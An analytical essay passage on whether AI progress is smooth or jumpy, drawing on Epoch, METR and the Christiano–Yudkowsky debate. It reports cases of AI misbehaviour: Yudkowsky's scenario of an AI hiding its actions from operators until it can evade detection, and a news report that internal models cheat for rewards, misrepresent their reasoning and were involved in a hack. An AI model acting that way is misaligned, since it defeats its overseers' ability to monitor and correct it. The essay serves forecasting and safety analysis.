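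Hanson's argument holds for narrow innovations but not for general ones. Suppose a system's overall ability is the average of 20 skills that each improve by one unit a year. If an innovation adds ten units to one skill, the average rises by half a unit, or six months of progress. If it adds ten units to all 20 skills, the average rises by ten units, or ten years of progress.

AlphaZero was more general than AlphaGo, since the same method also learned chess and shogi. Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero's method with sorting algorithms and linear regression, simple tools that can do one kind of job extremely well in many subjects. He expects people to find more such tools, but thinks broad ability will require complicated combinations of many of them. In a later comment, Daniel Kokotajlo thought much of Yudkowsky (2017) also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those language models used a simple standard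 design with a great deal of computing, and did many tasks that had previously required specialised programs. This weakens Hanson's comparison with a nation, because one improvement to such a model can raise many skills at once.

Hanson asked for a dataset of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI have larger and more general gains than other software. A reader of his post offered one small example from the board game Arimaa. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year through changes that included two worth around 80 points each, a few worth 25 to 35, and many smaller ones. In DeepMind's Go programs, a single change to the network's design could add 600 points.

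AI Impacts was also cautious about AlphaZero. It asked whether anyone had previously tried to improve one system's ability to play several games. If nobody had, a jump on that measure would be weak evidence about AI that many people are trying to build. One jump among many AI projects would also raise the expected number of others only slightly, and would not help predict where they might happen. The group would take the possibility of jumps near human-level AI more seriously if recent AI had produced at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress on a measure that people had already worked on.

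Go comes close to meeting that condition, because the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was about seven to twelve years ahead of the trend. Go would be the third AI trend in the survey, after chess and image recognition, neither of which had a ten-year jump. But a rate of one in three would be misleading for AI as a whole, since Go would be added because AlphaGo surprised people.

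## Is progress at the frontier of AI smooth now?

Since 2023, the best general AI models have improved fairly steadily on broad measures of ability. They jumped once, in late 2024, by less than a year's worth of progress, and have improved about twice as fast since then. A narrower measure, how well OpenAI's models predict text, changed much more abruptly in 2026.

### Who holds the records?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch lists 23 record-setting models released between March 2023 and June 2026, all built by three companies. OpenAI built 14, Google DeepMind five and Anthropic four. Stanford University's AI Index, which counts a much wider range of notable models, found that nearly 90% of those released in 2024 came from industry, up from 60% in 2023.

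Several other companies are close behind the leaders. The table shows each company's best public score as of mid-August 2026 and how many months behind the top score that puts it, at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
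| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

The scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied. Eight companies were within about half a year of one another, whereas the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about six years of ordinary progress ahead of Crazy Stone.

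Spending has also grown quickly, but it has not jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year, the exception Christiano named. Nobody publishes a total for AI research. The nearest public figure is capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, much of it on data centres for AI. They spent roughly $400 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, a rise of around 60%. A tenfold rise from there would bring annual spending to over a fifth of the size of the American economy.

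Much of that equipment serves customers, so research budgets are far smaller. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. A company could therefore increase its research effort much faster than its total spending, by moving machines from customers to research or by having AI do more of the research. Christiano stated his exception in dollars, so it might not cover a leap that resulted from such an increase.

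### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epoch AI joins many of them together. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

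This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through models that were tested on both benchmarks.

As with Elo, the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no dates or information about computing power, so it doesn't build in the roughly straight rise in scores over time. But a five-point gain at the top of the scale may represent a much larger or smaller improvement than a five-point gain lower down. Stretching the top of the scale would keep every model in the same order but make the line curve upwards.

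The index rose by about 6 points a year until OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, a skill they learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that turn out to be correct. The previous record was 130.0, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and o1-mini scored 136.6. At the unrounded old rate of 6.4 points a year, AI Impacts' formula gives

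(136.6 − 130.0) / 6.4 − 0.2 ≈ 0.8 years ahead of the trend

The faster progress that followed has had a larger effect than the initial jump. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was nearly three years ahead of the old trend line. About nine months of that lead came from the jump and the rest from two years of faster progress. No later record has been more than about six weeks ahead of the new line, but Epoch AI fitted the line to those same records, so they look more regular than they would have to someone forecasting them in advance.

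Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this pattern more strictly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started with a jump and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the break may be less sharp than it looks. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for such conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

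The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may be weaker in other fields.

This episode fits Christiano's premise about crowded fields fairly well. In one of the best-funded fields in the world, a new method from a leading company moved the record less than a year ahead of its trend. His argument about easy gains doesn't cover the lasting rise in pace, because it concerns single leaps and gives no reason to expect the pace to stay constant.

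### Did the whole field speed up, or one company at a time?

The industry's straight trend lines may hide sharper changes inside companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the speed-up of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models improved at their old pace until late 2025, then about twice as fast, a speed-up similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI's models held most of the records after its own speed-up, so the industry's trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. On this reading, both speed-ups came from one improvement in method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the two companies adopted about a year apart.

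A competing explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to study this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment also states that the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

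Even the published graph can be read in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws it with a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump and a steeper slope fit the points quite well. With so few models, the reading depends largely on which ones the analyst includes in each line.

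If nostalgebraist is right, a major method took about a year to have its full effect at a second leading company. That delay is close to the lead DeepMind's first AlphaGo had over its imitators, even though AI companies now have far more money and people than the Go programmers did.

### From one hour to 27

METR's best-known measure expresses ability in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group builds it in three steps:

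1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task in human time. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

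In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The two end points alone imply a doubling every four months or so. Either figure is much faster than METR's original estimate of seven months, which covered 2019 to early 2025. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, and at the old pace that would have needed

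4.75 × 7 months ≈ 33 months

The record would then have reached 27 hours around December 2027, about 13 months later than it did. This lead built up over a series of models. In April, Epoch AI had found that both the time horizons and its own index made a small jump with the first reasoning models and rose more steeply afterwards.

Small jumps would be hard to see in these data. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the strongest models. At the current pace, a factor of two is three or four months of progress. METR had also warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the latest results come from a different, harder set of tasks.

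But nobody could have missed a jump as large as AlphaGo's. A record seven years ahead of the old trend would be twelve doublings above it. That would have taken the horizon from one hour to about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, in a single release.

The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In the November tests, models did worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Progress on other work can therefore be slow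 or irregular even while progress on software tasks is smooth and exponential.

### A sharp break in pretraining loss

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly they do this on text they have not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

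loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.84. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures, which developers usually keep secret. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use the measure to agree on limits to the pace of progress. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

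| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from then on, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the old one:

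(0.156 × 0.75) / 0.022 − 0.75 ≈ 4.6 years ahead of the trend

On this measure, OpenAI's models moved nearly as far ahead of their past trend in 2026 as the first AlphaGo did in 2015. The gain was spread over several models, so the published data suggest something more like a steeper trend than a single jump.

The trend before 2026 is a poor baseline, however, because it was mostly one early improvement followed by a long pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as a fall of 0.022 a year would total over the entire slow period.

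gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the pause and the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and then made use of computing power it had not been able to use well before. If we ignore the break and draw one line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in September 2026, the average fall is about 0.043 a year, twice METR's earlier rate, and much of the apparent acceleration is catching up.

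Christiano's premise rules out sudden gains mainly for projects that already hold the record. OpenAI held the record on general ability for most of this period, but it may have been behind in pretraining. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. The two companies measured loss on different test data, so their figures can't establish who was ahead.

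The measurements are also in doubt. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's set of unseen text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the figures could understate progress in the slow years.

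### Why the measures disagree

The combined index sped up in September 2024, when the loss was almost flat. The loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, but the index stayed roughly on its existing trend. Yudkowsky described this kind of mismatch with his example of AI chips.

The first difference arises because pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that gap came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. At equal loss, their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as the record for such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

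It is less clear why faster pretraining has not made the index rise faster. Three METR researchers suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that gains a lot from writing at length can score well on benchmarks even if its basic predictions are mediocre. The index is also an average over many tests, and its scale has no fixed relation to loss, so there is no strong reason for progress on both to speed up at the same time.

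The loss curve also did not show what the models would be able to do. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki marked the level at which important mathematical results began, but only after they had arrived. He did forecast transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and that may not take long to test. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the 2026 rate, but nearly three years at the earlier rate.

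### More from algorithms than from machines

Progress in a crowded field might be smooth because everyone buys more computers at a steady rate. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent gains in capabilities have come more from better algorithms than from extra compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

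Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If training compute had grown fourfold each year for the three years after its release, a leading model would have used over 10^27. Some of Anthropic's record-setting models therefore used less than a tenth of what the old trend predicted, so anyone who forecast their abilities from that trend was relying on the wrong quantity.

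*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic progress, which here includes better training data, reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. That is well below the sixfold estimate, but the experiment stopped at 10^19 operations, left out reinforcement learning and could not include the laboratories' secret methods.

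If ideas contribute more than machines, the effort premise in Christiano's argument becomes harder to check, because outsiders can estimate a company's chip purchases more easily than its progress on ideas. Progress could still be smooth, since hundreds of small improvements to data and training can add up to a steady sixfold gain. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

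### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its safety planning, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually. If this is right, developers can test and fix their safety methods before dangerous systems arrive.

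Even if AI abilities rise smoothly with research effort, they could still rise very fast over time. If AI systems took over research, the effective research effort could multiply within months, and abilities could rise with it. AlphaGo would be weak evidence against the assumption of smooth progress because the effort that went into Go had also risen suddenly.

The combined index is good evidence that overall ability has improved fairly smoothly. The first reasoning models are the hardest case to fit with this conclusion. They were less than a year ahead of the trend, but developers had also begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning and on computing for each answer, so it is unclear whether the inputs had risen gradually.

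Continuity in general ability does not extend to every particular skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some abilities appear abruptly and are hard to predict, even when overall performance improves steadily. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it:

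chance of success = (chance of getting each step right)^50

A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. Its success rate rises to 61% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 95% if it does so 99.9% of the time. Someone who tests only the complete task sees an ability appear almost from nowhere, even though errors on the steps fell gradually. Testing the steps can sometimes give developers a warning, but only if they know in advance which ones to test.

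### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a forecast they disagreed on, and in late 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in February 2022, sets out the terms of the bet.

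Yudkowsky won the bet in the last possible year. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. Official graders marked DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

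The result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Both forecasters had considered the outcome unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who thought them equally reliable beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. In the 2022 post, Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that concentrated engineering effort could outpace the slow improvement of general models.

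The way the medal was won fits his view better than the date does. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one short of gold. They needed up to three days for some problems, and people had to translate the questions into a formal language before the systems could start. A year later, two competing companies reached the gold threshold within days of each other, with identical scores. In Go, by contrast, a single company went from having no public program to beating a professional.

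Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any contest in those years. In 2025 the hardest was the sixth problem, about covering a large grid with rectangular tiles, and neither company's model solved it.

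## How can smooth progress still open a sudden gap?

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that a jump can follow even when everything has behaved smoothly. The fairly steady improvement of the best AI models since 2023 doesn't prove him wrong, because a trend in overall ability may leave out whatever determines when that ability starts to matter. This can happen in at least five ways. Some would give years of warning to anyone who followed the right figures, but in others those figures would be secret.

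### A faster technology that can't compete yet

Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. The speed record for passenger liners rose by 0.3 knots a year, from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 knots in 1909. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts puts this flight 351 years ahead of the trend.

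Aeroplanes got faster gradually. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet at a time, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. By the time an aeroplane could fly that far, 16 years of improvement at roughly 9% a year had made aeroplanes four times as fast as liners.

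An invented example shows where the jump comes from. Suppose a record stands at 100 and grows by 5% a year. A new technology starts at 10 and grows by 60% a year, but for some unrelated reason it can't enter the contest until year 8:

old record in year 8 = 100 × 1.05^8 ≈ 148

newcomer in year 8 = 10 × 1.6^8 ≈ 429

jump = ln(429 / 148) / ln 1.05 ≈ 22 years

Both technologies improved at a constant rate. The newcomer caught up after about five and a half years. If it had been able to enter then, the record would have shown a change of slope but no jump. Each further year of waiting adds almost nine years to the jump.

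AI Impacts treats the slow progress of the liners as weak evidence that a measure jumps less when people pay attention to it. That attention gave only limited protection against a jump. Competition between liners kept the record improving smoothly while ships held it, but did not delay the aeroplane.

Christiano answered in the 2021 chat that when there are several trend lines, he would extend each of them and estimate where they cross. This would have worked well for the first intercontinental missile, which was another huge jump in speed across the Atlantic. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest route across the ocean. Any missile that could make the crossing would therefore beat the existing record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could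 have forecast this. When the Soviet Union tested its missile in 1957, the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

Forecasting of this kind requires knowing where the threshold is. Everybody knew the width of the Atlantic, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for flying across it. Some thresholds in AI are nearly as clear. Yudkowsky gives the example of a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless until it handles the rest. Engineers can at least count the car's failures as they become rarer.

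His more worrying example is an AI that is learning to hide its actions from its operators. An AI that could conceal 95% of its actions would still expect to be caught, so it would have good reason to behave well, but that reason would disappear once it could conceal everything. The skill could improve smoothly while the behaviour changed all at once, and Yudkowsky expects that the operators would have taken the earlier good behaviour as reassurance. The skill would still follow a trend line, but nobody could rely on measuring it, because the AI would be getting better at defeating the measurement.

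### An important use that few people have tried

Yudkowsky's remark about smooth progress was originally about a specialised application. He imagined that AI as a whole might attract trillions of dollars and grow steadily, while the most important technology came from a small part of the industry. Somebody could then invest a billion dollars in that part before anyone else had invested a hundred million. This would repeat what happened in Go, but within a heavily funded industry.

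Christiano agreed that his view ruled this out, at least on some precise definition of the corner. He thought it unlikely because "it's all the same stuff", and a technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with everything else people do with machine learning. If a company discovered such a technique, its competitors would soon use it to sell translation or software.

He also proposed a way to test whether someone could build world-changing AI with hardly any warning. If so, other people should occasionally create products worth $100 billion a year with as little warning. He is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen for its success.

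Yudkowsky answered with the example of Bitcoin. A year before it appeared, he said, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He thinks regulation explains part of this. Authorities had already made an earlier form of digital money illegal, so a version that was 10% better would have earned nothing, and only an invention that could get round the rules was worth having. By the same reasoning, a company might have technology good enough for a true self-driving car years before it could get permission to sell one, so we could infer little about the technology from the lack of products.

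Christiano considered Bitcoin small even compared with the AI industry of 2021. He also listed businesses where he expected regulators to interfere less, such as factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Only some countries would need to let these businesses grow.

Developments since then have mostly supported Christiano's claim that AI is all the same stuff. The same general models write software, prove theorems and help with research, and improving them tends to help with several of these uses at once. In 2021 it was easier to imagine that the decisive technique would be useless for ordinary work.

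But general models have also made it much easier to start on a neglected application. OpenAI did not need years of specialised work on fluid mechanics before its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. If a general model becomes good enough for some task in January and nobody seriously tries it until December, the record on that task will jump by a year's worth of general progress, even if the model itself improved smoothly.

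So a forecaster trying to anticipate this kind of surprise would do better to look for valuable tasks that people have tested only on old models, or have never seriously attempted, rather than watch the industry's total spending. Listing all of these tasks is difficult, because anyone who could do it would already know most of the best ideas for new applications.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

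A company can also improve its AI steadily but show the results only occasionally. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than anything they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public.

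Models trained by reinforcement learning get better at cheating for rewards as they become more capable. Researchers used to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before acting. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning and sometimes misrepresent it. Staff have therefore discussed whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

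These sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no figure for the gap, so we can't express it in months. There is some public evidence that the gap exists. An unreleased research version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Secrecy by itself doesn't produce a jump in the sense that AI Impacts uses. Epoch AI's index of general ability has been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose that every leading company stopped releasing models for 18 months, kept improving at the same pace, and then released its best one. The public record would rise by 21 points in a day:

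21 / 14 − 1.5 = 0 years ahead of the trend

The new record would be exactly where the old trend predicted. People who use AI, or defend computers against it, would still have to deal with a year and a half of progress overnight. If private progress had run twice as fast in the meantime, the record would rise by 42 points:

42 / 14 − 1.5 = 1.5 years ahead of the trend

Outsiders would then see a jump where the company's own staff had seen a change of slope.

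Christiano expected something like this on a small scale. He told Yudkowsky that AI would become more useful quite smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". On this view, the size of a sudden improvement at release depends partly on when the developer chose to release. Yudkowsky worries about the unreleased version. He expected prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale, and saw no reason why a dangerous one would have to become a product first.

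The companies' own statements give his concern some support. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins during training. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

A better reason to doubt that large private gaps will last is that secrecy is expensive and hard to maintain. A company that doesn't release its best model loses sales to competitors that do, and information gets out anyway, as it did when two dozen people talked to a reporter. However, the commercial pressure to release may be weaker than it looks. Some people in the industry would like the leading companies to keep their strongest models private and sell products based on them for business, science and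 mathematics. That would bring in revenue without letting outsiders test the models freely. OpenAI also told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, so private leads may grow for safety reasons too.

Outsiders would see some signs, such as longer intervals between releases or results that no public model can reproduce. The usual measurements would help less, since the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, for example, are for public models. METR saw more inside Anthropic, but the company said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The information most useful to a forecaster would often help a competitor too, so a company has good commercial reasons to hide it.

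### When each improvement helps to make the next

Yudkowsky's best-known reason to expect a sudden change is that AI can work on AI. He compares this to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The chain reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows until something stops it if the factor is above 1.

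The table shows how much activity remains after many rounds if each round is slightly smaller or slightly larger than the last.

| Rounds | Factor of 0.999 | Factor of 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | about 22,000 |

After 100 rounds, the two reactions differ by about a fifth, but after 10,000, one is nearly 500 million times as large as the other. The factors by which they multiply each round differ by only 0.2%, so a smooth change in a reactor's design can produce an abrupt change in what it does. Yudkowsky notes that an almost good enough reactor existed one hour before the first reactor sustained a chain reaction at the University of Chicago.

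Christiano replied that weaker self-improving systems will come years before stronger ones. If an AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, some earlier AI could have done it in a month, and that one would already have transformed the world. He expected the time needed to fall along a regular curve, perhaps halving each year. On that assumption, an AI that needs two years would arrive 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish long before the faster one existed.

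Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not the interval. He suggested that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement may arrive a month before one that is great at it. Cotra, who took part in the same conversation, helped them state exactly what they disagreed about, which was whether the AI that needs two years arrives more than two years before the AI that needs two hours.

The reactor comparison also leaves out the people who are already improving AI. Suppose that they contribute one unit of progress in each round, and that every unit leads to k more units in the next round. For k below 1, total progress settles at

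progress per round = 1 / (1 − k)

This is twice what people achieve alone when k is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Real reactors behave the same way when they have an outside source of neutrons. On this model, AI research should speed up a great deal before the process can sustain itself, and anybody who measured the speed would notice. The model supports Christiano's expectation of a warning but doesn't predict how long the warning would last, which depends on how quickly k rises.

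METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which gives a rough value for k. If AI caused the whole acceleration, k would be about 0.5, or between 0.2 and 0.7 across METR's range of estimates. Other causes may have contributed, so k is probably lower.

A doubling is also the milestone Christiano named in 2021. He predicted that AI would at some point make the whole field progress twice as fast, well before anything more dramatic. If METR is right, one leading company has reached it while the world outside still looks fairly normal, which fits his account. But he added that the next doubling of speed might take only six months, and the one after that three. If each took half as long as the last, all the later doublings together would take

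6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Real research would run into some limit before then. Still, even if events unfold gradually, little time could pass between a clear warning and extremely rapid progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

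Whether it will compound is a separate matter. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links:

1. Better models do more research work.
2. More research work raises the total research effort, unless something else is in short supply.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in useful work. He learned less about the second link. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running out of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that limit. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and some new methods may show their value only in training runs larger than any so far. He also considers the third link somewhat stronger, because reinforcement learning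 made progress easier for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. He now expects full automation much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

Mowshowitz is more worried by the same report and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. I find Davidson's caution more persuasive, because a limit that begins to matter at four times the old speed would be hard to detect at twice the old speed.

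Christiano described how this feedback could produce another AlphaGo. If research on self-improvement were like research on Go, he said, it might go from "a few individuals" to Google spending $10 billion on it over a few years. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, and then one day became willing. In both cases, the technology improves gradually but the effort put into it increases suddenly, which is also how he explains what happened in Go.

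AI agents make such a rise in effort easier. A company needs years to recruit ten thousand researchers, but it can start ten thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the chips. OpenAI did roughly that in September when it moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Once models can do the researchers' work, a crowded field is less protected from sudden jumps, because a company already in it may be able to multiply its total effort even though no newcomer could.

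### The same lead in a faster field

In the last case, nobody speeds up more than anybody else. Two developers improve at the same rate, one a fixed number of months behind the other, and the field as a whole accelerates. The leader's advantage is

ratio of capability = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. At that rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's time horizon 1.35 times as long as the follower's. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the ratio is 1.78. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

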